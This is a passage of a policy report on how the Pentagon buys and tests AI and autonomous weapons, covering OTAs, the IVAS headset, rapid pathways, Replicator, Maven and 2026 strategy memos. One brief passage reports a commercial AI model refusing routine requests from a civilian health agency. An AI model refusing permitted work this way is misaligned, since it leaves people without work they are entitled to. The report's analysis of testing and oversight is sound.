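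The Pentagon committed $18 billion through OTAs in fiscal year 2024, bringing the four-year total to $62.9 billion. Prototypes accounted for 90% of that total. Ten of the 18 weapon efforts had moved, or planned to move, to standard contracts for further development, testing and production. Two planned to use the noncompetitive route to production, and four had no settled path. The remaining two, both satellite programs, planned to have no production phase. They intended to deploy more than 100 satellites by 2026 and replace them with later generations, each under new prototype OTAs.

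A prototype can enter service without a production decision, in which case the agreement's definition of success no longer controls when troops start relying on it. The Army, for example, fielded two directed-energy air defense weapons (a category that includes lasers and microwaves) before either entered production. Testers therefore need agreement terms that apply before any operational use as well as before production.

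Officials said they switched to standard contracts partly because they wanted the right to end a contract unilaterally and more insight into costs. One official who had handled a production OTA thought the government would have got a better deal under a standard contract. Some Army officials had wanted to use OTAs for production, but their leaders told them the efforts were too expensive. Others could not use the noncompetitive route because their technology needed more development or they still had to plan for maintenance. The switch caused only minor problems, including delays of up to three months while companies adapted to government accounting rules.

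Production OTAs were more common for software and for commercial products modified for military use, which describes many AI systems. One example is the National Background Investigation Services, an IT system for vetting federal employees and contractors. The responsible agency had planned to deploy the system fully in 2019 but ran into delays. It still awarded a production OTA in 2021 and had committed $324 million by April 2025.

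The Pentagon cannot determine how many prototype OTAs lead to production. It tracks production OTAs but has no reliable record of standard contracts that follow from prototypes. Its report to Congress for fiscal year 2023 listed 48 such contracts, but GAO found that only seven belonged on the list. Most of the others were OTAs. Officials said they had accidentally left a field out of their request for data. The department agreed to GAO's recommendation to set up a tracking system, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in January 2026.

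Better tracking alone would not show whether OTAs produce good systems. The Defense Innovation Unit, which keeps its own records, moved 62 projects into production from 450 prototype OTAs between fiscal years 2016 and 2023, or about 14%. A low rate could mean that tests eliminated bad products or that good ones found no buyer. To tell the difference, the Pentagon would need to connect each award to the system's test results and later performance.

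### The Army's augmented-reality headset

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) was a headset that showed soldiers maps, night vision and the view through their rifle sights. Microsoft adapted it from its commercial HoloLens 2 headset. IVAS was more a decision aid than an AI system, although early versions could translate text and identify persons of interest. It is relevant here because the Army signed a very large production agreement while important questions about its performance remained open.

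Microsoft received a prototype OTA worth $479 million in 2018, according to Inside Defense's *Army awards Microsoft contract worth up to $21.9B for IVAS*. The Army put IVAS on the middle-tier pathway, which has tight deadlines, and planned four versions in quick succession.

Soldiers and marines tried the second version of the headset in October and November 2019. *FY20 Army Programs*, from the independent test office DOT&E, reports that conventional troops generally liked it. Special Forces soldiers and Army Rangers thought most of its functions were no better than the equipment they already had. The GPS sometimes gave the wrong position, the night sensors were too poor for some navigation, and the shock of firing a rifle could make the screen go blank or freeze. The headset was least useful indoors, at night and close to the enemy, conditions in which infantry often fight. Because this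 was an experiment with prototypes, the Army did not submit the test plan to DOT&E for approval.

Soldiers and marines tested a more rugged third version in the fall of 2020. An Army article carried by DVIDS quoted a squad leader who saw in it "how we're going to fight on the battlefield of the future," but the test also revealed problems. In December 2020 the Pentagon's acquisition chief authorized the Army to buy up to 10,000 units of the fourth version, according to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*. The Army had to verify that it had corrected those problems before it could begin operational testing or give the headsets to units, but not before paying for them.

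Congress cut procurement funds for the Army's IVAS program. The Army told Janes that it had dealt with most of the faults found in 2019 or would do so before fielding (*US Army IVAS problems fixed since DOT&E findings*). On March 26, 2021, the Army awarded Microsoft a fixed-price production other transaction agreement (Breaking Defense, *IVAS Microsoft award worth up to $21.9B*, 2021).

By the production award in March 2021, soldiers had completed three major tests of prototypes, but the main user test of the fourth version, the one the Army intended to produce, did not begin until April 19. The results of that test and another in July led the Army to postpone its operational test from September 2021 to mid-2022. DOT&E did not approve a test strategy until May 2022, 14 months after the award.

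In June 2022 an infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the IVAS headset and one with its existing equipment. It was more successful with the existing equipment, according to DOT&E's next annual report. In one live-fire exercise, soldiers wearing the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. Most reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, nausea or eyestrain. The night sensors, display, field of view and connection to the rifle sight had not improved since earlier tests.

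Two months before that test, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that the Army had surveyed soldiers about the headset but never set a minimum level of user acceptance. It warned that the Army could waste up to $21.88 billion on equipment that soldiers might not want to use. The Army replied that the figure was the ceiling on a ten-year agreement and included possible sales to other services and foreign countries. It also argued that acceptance was too subjective for a fixed standard, since soldiers had initially disliked night vision goggles and machine guns.

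The Army was right about the money, since it could order headsets in batches and spent about $1.8 billion on the whole program, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. Its argument about subjectivity has some merit for survey answers, but a unit's hit rate is easy to measure. If the prototype agreement had required soldiers to shoot at least as well with the headset as without it, the Army would have had to make that comparison before declaring success and awarding production.

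In December 2022 the Army ordered a redesign from Microsoft under the same production agreement, according to the U.S. Army's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System 1.2 development task order awarded* (2023). The Army said the new version was more reliable and worked better in low light, but was too expensive to produce at scale. After buying the nearly 10,000 earlier headsets, the Army decided not to field them. They are going into storage, though the Army may use some for tests.

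The OTA was only partly to blame, and a standard contract with the same requirements and order of events could have ended just as badly. The OTA's follow-on provision allowed the production award without a new competition, but the approval to start rapid fielding came under the middle-tier pathway. Malone (2026), in *Statement of Ms. Carmen Malone, Assistant Inspector General for Audit*, told Congress that the Army's rapidly changing requirements pushed the program toward immature technologies. GAO had identified 15 critical technologies in 2020, when the Army and the Pentagon's research office disagreed about how risky they were.

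### The extended-range howitzer

The Army's Extended Range Cannon Artillery effort also used a prototype OTA, awarded in 2019, and the middle-tier pathway. The Army wanted to increase the range of the Paladin, its self-propelled howitzer, by giving it a new turret and gun tube, but these could not withstand repeated firing in tests. The Army paused testing in December 2022 and canceled the effort the next year, before buying any production guns. GAO blames the immaturity of key technologies rather than the choice of an OTA.

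The howitzer and the headset used the same instrument and pathway, so neither the instrument nor the pathway can explain why the Army stopped the howitzer before production but bought thousands of headsets. Part of the reason may be that the howitzer failed more clearly. Firing damaged the gun, which officials could hardly ignore. The headset worked well for some users and tasks, and each new version offered hope of fixing the last one's faults. AI prototypes are likely to resemble the headset, because a model that works most of the time can always seem one update away from success. Agreements for AI prototypes therefore need numerical thresholds more than an agreement for a howitzer does.

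### How OTAs can improve testing

OTAs also make it easier to design good tests. Testers can join the negotiations, ask what a model can log, and adjust the terms before either side signs. Under a standard competition, they might have to write requirements without that conversation and discover later that the software cannot record what they need. Officials can also change their plans more easily as they learn. In one effort GAO examined, officials reopened the competition to add another deliverable, which they said would have been harder under a standard contract.

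The Pentagon's guide describes a success at an Air Force operations center that planned air-to-air refueling on a whiteboard. The agreement described the problem without giving detailed specifications, and the developers used feedback from users to build a scheduling application. It saved about $200,000 of fuel a day, and in May 2018 the Air Force gave the company a production OTA to spread its methods and software platform to other teams. The guide is partly meant to encourage the use of OTAs, so the Pentagon had reason to pick a favorable case. Planners also notice quickly if a tanker is in the wrong place, which makes refueling schedules easier to evaluate than target-recognition software, whose mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer.

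The government can also use OTAs to pay several companies to build competing prototypes. The Space Force used them to have four teams develop command software for its missile warning satellites. Standard contracts allow this too, but officials often found OTAs faster to award. If the government puts all the prototypes through the same tests, it learns what is achievable and does not have to rely on one company's account of what is too difficult. Because each company could lose to a competitor, it also has a reason to accept terms that it would resist if it were the only candidate.

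A competition can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose four teams each submit software that is 90% reliable, and each undergoes 20 trials. Any one team has a 12% chance of a perfect score, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the four will get one. The government would probably choose that team and could easily mistake its luck for superior engineering. Testers should therefore test the winner again on fresh cases before declaring the prototype successful.

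All this depends on agreements officers, who negotiate OTAs for the government. Officials in one part of the Pentagon told GAO they had turned down requests for production OTAs because they had too few experienced officers. The shortage could get worse if OTA use keeps growing while the department cuts its acquisition staff. An officer who has never bought a machine-learning model may not know to ask for a hidden test set, and the company has little reason to suggest one.

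## Rapid fielding programs

The Army's headset and its extended-range howitzer both used the middle tier of acquisition. The Pentagon's other fast routes are the urgent and software pathways. The fast pathways generally require less testing before fielding than the major capability pathway, but some involve testers and users earlier.

| Route | Deadline | Main testing before fielding | What can wait |
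|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Field in less than two years | A short assessment of performance and safety | Repairs to faults whose risks officials accept |
| Middle tier, rapid prototyping | Field a working prototype within five years | An operational demonstration | The full operational test that a major program needs |
| Middle tier, rapid fielding | Start production within six months and finish fielding within five years | A demonstration of performance, which can draw on earlier results | Further tests and improvements |
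| Software | Deliver a first usable version within about a year, then update it at least yearly | Repeated tests during development | Features that the first version does not need |

On every route, the independent test office approves the operational test plans of the programs on its oversight list. The services approve the rest.

### The urgent pathway

The urgent pathway serves troops who are fighting or about to fight. Estimated costs cannot exceed $525 million for development and testing or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. The Department of the Air Force's *Urgent Capability Acquisition* (2025) reprints these Pentagon-wide rules with the department's additions.

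A product bought through a rapid fielding program should normally need little development, use proven technology and be available at a fixed price. An AI model can meet the "proven" condition too easily, because software that has found tanks in desert images for years may never have been used on images of forests.

The official who approves the program's main steps also approves its testing. A full test master plan is usually unnecessary, and a short plan can set out the schedule, the types of test, and the equipment and conditions they need. If the program is on the independent test office's list, the office must receive the test plans 60 days before testing starts. For other programs, the service decides whether troops or testers should try the product in a "rapid and focused operational assessment" before deployment.

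The rules do not require the program to fix every known fault before deployment, even if the fault affects safety. The approving official consults the users and decides which risks to accept. The program must then tell the troops about known hazards so that they can adapt their tactics. Soldiers who know that cold drains a drone's batteries can keep them warm, but they can do much less about a target-recognition model whose mistakes follow no pattern they can learn.

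Some of the evidence comes only after deployment. Operational testers should assess the product in the field if practical, but the program can rely on user feedback instead. Within a year of deployment, the service must appoint an official to review the product and recommend scrapping it, keeping it for the current conflict or making it a regular program. If the service keeps the product for the conflict, it must renew that decision at least every two years. These requirements make it harder for an emergency purchase to become permanent without anyone reviewing how well it works.

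### The two middle-tier tracks

Congress created the middle tier, which has two tracks, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016. Rapid prototyping is for new technology and rapid fielding is for proven products, according to a briefing from the National Defense Industrial Association, an industry group (NDIA, 2019). Both tracks skipped the Pentagon's old process for approving requirements.

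A prototyping program must hold an operational demonstration. The service's operational test agency plans and runs it with representative units, missions and environments, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)*. The agency can hold one large event or a series of smaller ones. If the system's ability to survive attack or destroy its targets is critical to the mission or to protecting troops, the agency should examine it. The demonstration is a firmer requirement than the optional assessment on the urgent pathway, but less demanding than the operational test that a major program must complete before full-rate production.

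On the rapid fielding track, the service must show that the product performs well enough for current operations, but it can do this by assessing existing test results. Production has to start within six months, so officials have little time to run new tests. The quality of the evidence therefore depends on who ran the earlier tests.

The independent test office lists only about one in seven middle-tier programs for oversight, so the service that wants the product usually also approves its test plan.

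### The software pathway

Programs on the software pathway release a basic version early and improve it over time. Their test strategies must explain how testing will be repeated as the software changes, according to GAO's December 2025 study of test policies. Each program also needs a user agreement, in which the program manager and the office that wants the software commit to involving users throughout. The agreement specifies who decides what the software must do, whether users accept it and when it is ready to deploy.

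Frequent testing finds faults well but can leave little evidence about the version in use, because most of the trials were of earlier versions. A program that tests often may therefore still need a longer test of the version it plans to field.

In March 2025 Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred one for all software development, including software inside weapons. According to Albon's *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* (2025), many observers saw the memo as a first step toward changing how the military funds and tests software. A fighter's AI can now follow the software pathway while the aircraft stays on a slower one. Testers must then test each new AI model both by itself and in the aircraft.

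### GAO's comparison of test policies

GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices it had found at leading companies. These companies involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital models of the product and get user feedback throughout development. It found elements of these practices mainly in the policies for the software and urgent pathways. These elements were largely missing from the policies for the major capability and middle-tier pathways, which account for most spending on weapons.

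Programs on every pathway had to repeat their cybersecurity tests, but only software programs had to plan for repeated rounds of testing in general. The test policies called for user feedback only on the urgent pathway. Middle-tier programs did better at involving testers early, since the developmental testing policy gave testers a part in planning how to buy the system.

The major capability pathway is the slowest, yet it did poorly, as did one of the fast pathways, so faster did not always mean less rigorous. A long schedule does not help much if testers arrive after engineers have settled the design. Air Force testers told GAO that negotiating for a contractor's data and models had in some cases taken an extra year. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said testers had typically not shared their findings until they had signed the final report. In the meantime, engineers could keep building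 on a faulty design.

Program managers sometimes have reasons to keep testers away. Navy testers said some programs put off contacting them while working through technical problems, even though an outside tester might be most useful then. Testers also depend on programs to pay for digital tools. The Army has built digital models of its vehicle test ranges, which let it run many more trials and simulate weather that doesn't occur on the day of a live test.

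GAO's ratings cover the four practices that help a company develop a product quickly, but not how many trials the product must pass or whether an independent tester can delay it. The urgent pathway did comparatively well even though its rules let a service deploy equipment with known safety faults.

GAO rated written policies, not the quality of the resulting weapons. It examined documents from eight programs and found no evidence that the programs had used the practices in their testing. Officials from nearly half the programs said they had not asked testers for advice on their acquisition strategies.

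### The 13 recommendations

GAO made three similar recommendations to each of the Secretary of Defense, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy. It said each should revise its policies to give testers a say in acquisition strategies, require repeated testing with digital models, and set out how users will give feedback. In a thirteenth recommendation, GAO said the Secretary of Defense should have the acquisition chief require programs to obtain and use testers' advice. The department agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

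The agreement was weaker than it appears from these numbers. The Air Force accepted all three recommendations addressed to it but said existing policy already satisfied two of them. GAO had reviewed that policy and found it inadequate. The Pentagon's test officials said they lacked the authority to give testers a role in acquisition strategies until the acquisition chief acted on the thirteenth recommendation.

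The Navy rejected the recommendation on user feedback, pointing out that its programs already work with fleet operators to choose test tasks and conditions. GAO replied that this is not the same as a continuing process for users to comment on the system. For example, a sailor might help design a realistic test of a decision aid but have no way to report that the next version is harder to use.

The department and the Navy also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO clarified that the delays had several causes, including technical problems that programs discovered late. Reforms that cancel tests to save time would not remove those problems.

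### The November 2025 order

Hegseth announced his overhaul of the acquisition system on November 7, 2025, in a speech that used the word "speed" more than 25 times, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth*. Under the accompanying memorandum, the new portfolio acquisition executives are to put speed first when they decide on cost, schedule and performance. They are also to set up councils that can relax requirements and waive technical standards not set by law, according to the law firm Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025).

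The memorandum gave the department 150 days to rewrite its main acquisition instructions and cut required documents to the legal minimum. The rewrite matters most for the fast pathways. Title 10 requires an operational test for major weapons, so Hegseth cannot remove that test by order. The law that created the middle tier also calls for demonstrating prototypes in an operational environment, but a Pentagon instruction sets the detailed rules, and officials can change that instruction themselves.

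Other parts of the order affect testing in opposite directions. Within 180 days, the department was to issue guidance on permanent test environments in which it could quickly certify modified systems. These could be valuable for AI models that change every few weeks. In the same period, it was to develop contract incentives that reward early delivery and penalize delay, which give a company a reason not to investigate a strange result if stopping to do so would lose it a bonus.

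The U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, issued with the order, is more explicit about oversight. It calls for fewer "bureaucratic test managers" and more "actual testers," and it returns oversight to the services for most programs. Each program would tailor its test plan to its size and type. The strategy also calls for more automated testing and simulation, and for mature vendors to certify more of their own work.

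Parts of the strategy fit GAO's advice, especially the plans to combine different kinds of tests and share data. But the strategy also makes technical experts accountable to program leaders, and their role includes helping to reduce the testing needed for certification. An engineer who works for the program can spot problems early, but may find it hard to tell its leaders that the schedule must be delayed.

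The strategy also directs officials to delegate middle-tier approvals as far down as the law permits. It replaces the tier's advisory boards with a digital system that flags programs with worrying data on cost, schedule or performance. This system could catch a failing program sooner than an annual meeting would, but it could not flag an AI model that fails in snow if nobody had tested the model in those conditions.

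The 150 days ended on April 6, 2026. Two days later, the Pentagon amended its general instruction on acquisition pathways, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. As of June 2026, the log listed a new process for approving requirements but no new instruction on testing or on any individual pathway since the order. A month after the order, the Air Force reissued the urgent pathway rules with the Pentagon's 2019 text still in place.

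The services have moved faster on reorganization. The U.S. Air Force says it redesignated its acquisition leaders as portfolio executives in July 2026. In December, GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* reported that the services' reform plans did not fully adopt iterative development or give portfolio managers enough power to make trade-offs. GAO blamed this partly on hesitancy within the services and partly on the difficulty of integrating requirements, budgets and acquisition, which the services had long handled separately. The reforms could therefore reduce outside oversight before program staff have learned to test early and often.

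### Replicator

Replicator was the Pentagon's most prominent attempt to field autonomous weapons quickly. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced it in August 2023, mainly as a response to China's military growth. The goal was to field several thousand autonomous systems on land, at sea and in the air within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable," which a moderator at a panel discussion explained as meaning that the military could accept losing them (Brookings, 2025). The Defense Innovation Unit ran the effort.

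Replicator was a campaign run by senior Pentagon officials, not a separate acquisition pathway or type of contract. The services and combatant commands nominated products, and a group led by Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chose among them. Their choices included the Switchblade 600, a drone that carries a warhead and crashes into its target, and Anduril's Ghost-X and Altius drones. Choosing products that were nearly ready saved development time but made Replicator depend heavily on whatever tests the companies and services had already done.

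Responsible Statecraft reported that the Pentagon requested about $1 billion for Replicator over fiscal years 2024 and 2025, and that the program had no budget line of its own. The magazine put the price of a Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000, while some Ukrainian drones for the same purpose cost as little as $300.

A drone's price affects how many the military can afford to destroy in tests. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. If each trial destroys a drone, the drones would cost about $30 million at $100,000 each, but only about $90,000 at $300 each. The cheaper drones may have a shorter range and a smaller warhead, so they are not full substitutes.

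Even proven drones might not work together, so the Defense Innovation Unit also hired companies, including L3Harris and Anduril, to develop software for coordinating groups of drones. L3Harris was the company whose autonomy contract the unit paused after the drone-boat collision in 2025.

By the August 2025 deadline, the military had apparently received hundreds of systems instead of thousands, though the exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Officials told MeriTalk that the Pentagon had thousands more on contract. People familiar with the effort said the military had struggled to work out how to use some of the systems.

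The shortfall alone says little about whether testing was adequate. Testers might have held back unreliable drones, or factories might simply have been slow.

Replicator's supporters argue that its larger purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys technology. Members of the team that launched it wrote in an account published by Harvard's Belfer Center that Replicator "was never just about buying drones." They know the history well but have an obvious interest in having the program judged a success. Whether they are right depends partly on whether later programs use Replicator's test results and working methods or start again.

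### Replicator's successors

The Pentagon soon divided the work among other organizations. Replicator 2, announced in September 2024, was meant to supply defenses against small drones. In August 2025 a new joint task force took over that work. Its first purchase, in January 2026, was just two drones that catch other drones. A separate group under Special Operations Command took over the original effort and reportedly focused on larger, longer-range attack drones for the Pacific.

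On September 30, 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star commander. Owen West, who took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, leads Project Agincourt, the team setting up the command. A November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027, as the start date for the command's initial operations, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

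The command needs authorization from Congress. The team planned to discuss its proposed acquisition powers with lawmakers by the end of December. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

A command that both buys and uses drones could improve testing. Its troops would suffer from bad purchases, and operators could report faults directly to the people managing the contracts. But its leaders would be under pressure to show that autonomous weapons work, so they would have a reason to excuse a disappointing trial. Vincent reports milestones for naming a commander and creating careers in robotics, but none for testing. The memo is only a page long, so the detailed plans could still give an independent tester a role.

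Moving programs between organizations can also interrupt testing. If a new office takes over a contract without the old office's logs, it may repeat tests or trust a drone that has already failed. The simplest remedy is to transfer the complete record of trials, failures and software versions along with the drones.

### The costs of delay and of hidden faults

In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles to protect troops from roadside bombs. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that Marine Corps officials had not acted promptly on the request. Secretary of Defense Robert Gates did not make the vehicles the department's top acquisition priority until May 2007. In the meantime, many troops patrolled in Humvees, whose flat bottoms gave much less protection from a blast underneath.

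The case is strong evidence that delay can lead to deaths, but most of this delay came from officials failing to decide whether to buy the vehicles, not from testing. Once they gave the program priority, they ordered vehicles from several companies and continued testing during production, fixing the faults they found. A faster decision in 2005 would have left time for both testing and earlier delivery.

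In 1964 the Army approved a different gunpowder for the M16 rifle's ammunition without enough testing. The new powder made the rifle fire faster and left more residue, and many soldiers in Vietnam lacked cleaning equipment. Rifles jammed in combat, and some soldiers died trying to clear them. A congressional investigation in 1967 concluded that test data had not justified the change of powder. The rifle's good early record had encouraged confidence in what was, in effect, a different weapon. People can likewise place too much confidence in an updated AI model because the earlier version performed well.

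A test is worth the delay if it prevents more casualties than the delay causes. Suppose a new system would prevent five casualties a month, but there is some chance, p, that it has a hidden fault that would cause 60 casualties before anyone identified it. A three-month test would find the fault 80% of the time, and engineers could then fix it immediately. The delay would lead to 15 casualties, and the test would prevent 0.8 × 60 × p, or 48p, on average. The test is therefore worthwhile if p is more than about 31%.

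A one-month test that finds the fault only half the time results in five casualties and prevents 30p, so it is worthwhile if p is more than about 17%. If p is 25%, the short test reduces total casualties, while the long one increases them. This supports a brief assessment on the urgent pathway, as long as testers concentrate on the faults most likely to kill people.

Some useful tests of AI take very little time. Suppose testers could run a new model on stored images in two days, and the test would catch a serious fault, if there were one, 30% of the time. The delay would result in about a third of a casualty on average, and the test would be worthwhile even if the chance of a serious fault were only 2%. The military can run this kind of test quickly only if it has collected and labeled the images before the emergency begins.

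## General-purpose AI models bought as decision aids

A commercial language model can reach troops sooner than most drones in the rapid fielding programs, because a laboratory has already released it to the public. The laboratory will have tested its general abilities and looked for behavior that would worry any customer. But a staff officer might use it to rank targets or summarize intelligence reports, and someone has to test separately whether it does those jobs well.

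### How a model reaches a military user

The Pentagon buys some models directly from AI labs. On July 14, 2025, the CDAO (2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision. Anthropic described its deal as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement (OTA). The company planned to fine-tune prototypes (train them further) on defense data and to exchange performance data with the department. Neither the CDAO's announcement nor Anthropic's describes the tests a prototype must pass.

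An integrator, a company that combines several firms' products into one system, can also offer a model inside its own software. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, a reposted news article, describes how Palantir did this with Anthropic's model, Claude, on an Amazon-hosted platform approved for data up to the "secret" level. The CDAO has also supplied language models through several existing platforms, including the Maven Smart System. When the department buys a model this way, its contract is normally with the integrator, and the department may have no right to see the laboratory's test records unless the integrator obtained that right.

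Since late 2025, personnel have also been able to use commercial models through GenAI.mil, a department-wide platform. The platform had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to a Pentagon statement reported by DW. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives official figures of 80,000 users for all commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026, or about 43% of the department's workforce. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said AI could cut the staff time for a report to Congress from 200 hours to five. These figures indicate that the tools are popular and may save time, but they don't measure the accuracy of the reports.

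Federal agencies often buy AI as a service, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The vendor provides capabilities and outputs on an ongoing basis instead of delivering a finished product. Officials running some of the most sophisticated projects told GAO that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms. If the service changes over time, the agency needs to keep testing it for as long as it is in use.

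### Who tests each part

| What needs testing | Who is best placed to test it | What the test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general model | The laboratory | General ability and resistance to common kinds of misuse | How the model performs on military data and tasks |
| The platform | The integrator | Whether the model, data and displays work together | Whether the advice is sound |
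| Security | Government security officials | Whether intruders could reach the data | Whether the answers are right |
| The military task | The command or program office, with independent testers | Whether users decide better with the system than without it | Rare situations and later versions |

Someone is clearly responsible for each of the first three kinds of test. The laboratory tests its model so it can sell it to all kinds of customers, the integrator tests its product because it has to run, and security officials test software because they can keep it off a network. No one is as clearly responsible for testing the model on the military task, especially when a command gets the model as an extra feature of software it already uses.

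Even the laboratory's own tests may not apply fully to the version the military uses. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the commercial Claude differs from Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only recorded a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic could not see. A test showing that the commercial safeguards block a dangerous request would therefore reveal little about Claude Gov.

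In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian health agency. Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to resolve the problem. A trial with prompts from the agency's daily work would probably have revealed the refusals before staff depended on the model.

Testing a decision aid's models separately cannot show how many of their errors users will catch. Suppose an aid recommends 1,000 targets. Its vision model misidentifies the object in 5% of cases, and its language model adds a serious error to 2% of the remaining 950. That makes 69 bad recommendations (50 + 19). If officers catch 80% of them, about 14 get through. If the officers are rushed and catch only 20%, about 55 get through. The companies can estimate their models' error rates, but measuring how many errors officers catch requires a trial in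 which they work at a realistic pace.

Such a trial needs many bad recommendations. With 200, testers could estimate an 80% catch rate to within about six percentage points. At the error rate in the example, they would need about 2,900 ordinary recommendations to get 200 bad ones. Planting errors is quicker, but officers who see too many will become more suspicious than they would be in a real operation.

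### The Maven Smart System

Maven refers to both a government program and a software platform. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs the program, which uses computer vision to find potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Palantir makes the platform, the Maven Smart System, which has also given users access to language models. GAO's account of Maven's contracts covers the NGA program, so it may not apply to the Pentagon's deal with Palantir.

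The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. NGA officials told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold companies to weekly software deliveries. They wrote more specific AI requirements into later contracts and are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts. They also tried out several companies' products under relatively small contracts before committing to larger purchases. Data ownership was harder to settle, and after a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff, the officials still wanted more training on writing the clauses that cover it.

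Small trial contracts are a good way to compare vendors, and Maven's later contracts should make poor performance easier to penalize. But companies did years of work before officials had these contracting tools, and GAO's account does not include the performance thresholds or any test scores.

In 2026 the US military used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite the Pentagon's figure of 13,000 strikes over 38 days, which averages about 342 a day. Citing a Washington Post article, they also write that Central Command, which is responsible for US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They cite the book *Project Maven* for a faster pace of 5,000 in a single day.

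All three figures measure volume. The strike count covers the whole campaign and does not show how many targets came from Maven, how many of Maven's suggestions officers rejected, or how many strikes hit something other than what officers expected. Even a low rejection rate would be ambiguous, since the software might be excellent or officers might be deferring to it too readily. To measure accuracy, evaluators would need to compare a random sample of suggestions, including rejected ones, with later imagery or other independent evidence.

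The reported pace also affects how evaluators should design a trial. If officers spent ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets, the checks would take 167 hours, enough to occupy seven people for 24 hours without a break. A trial that gives officers an hour for each target could make the system look much safer than it would be in a campaign like this one.

### The January 2026 strategy

In its AI strategy, which Hegseth signed on January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) put speed ahead of almost everything else. It treated moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment," where alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what people intend.

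The memo sets a goal of deploying newly released models within 30 days but does not say which tests must fit into that time. The goal is the same for a model that drafts letters and one that helps choose targets. The wording leaves some room for caution, because the department could be able to deploy every model that quickly and still hold one back.

The memo also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the research chief and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth said barriers in areas such as testing and contracting now count "as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

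The board cannot waive the operational test that Congress requires for major weapons, but a language model bought as a service will rarely be a major weapons program. The board could apparently waive the procedures in the department's AI testing manual, because the manual is policy rather than law. The manual excludes generative AI, though, so the board has less to waive for language models.

The strategy's metrics could weaken testing more than any single waiver. The CDAO must track how quickly the main projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding is to depend mainly on usage and mission effects. Accuracy could count as a mission effect, but the memo does not require this. Usage is much easier to measure, and people may use a convenient tool heavily without noticing its mistakes.

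Other parts of the strategy could help testers. The CDAO can order the release of department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and any office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal within seven days. Testers could use this data to build realistic test sets. Program managers must also require interfaces that let another company connect its software without the prime contractor's help. Testers could use these interfaces to run the test sets on several models.

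The strategy called for first demonstrations of seven priority projects within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is developing AI agents for decisions ranging from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 5, 2026) gives assurance a more prominent place by making it one of four policy "pillars", alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Under that pillar, it requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and calls for "rigorous" testing. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Officials therefore have to specify those conditions before anyone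 can test whether a model is reliable.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could greatly help testers, because a company could not quietly replace the version they tested with a materially different one. But the rule would not ensure that anyone retests a new version before approving it.

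The Secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Agencies had the same deadline to revise their purchasing processes so that they could adopt the most advanced models rapidly. The memorandum does not require the test methods to be finished before agencies use the new processes, so officials could start buying models before they had agreed how to test them. It also calls for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

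Kane and Chaudhry criticize the memorandum for not naming an office responsible for assurance or directing money to it. They are partly right, because the memorandum assigns the test methods and a joint assurance strategy to particular officials but does not specify who decides whether a model is good enough for a particular mission. They also write that it mandates deploying new models within a month, but that target comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum sets no such deadline.

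### Usage limits and the Anthropic dispute

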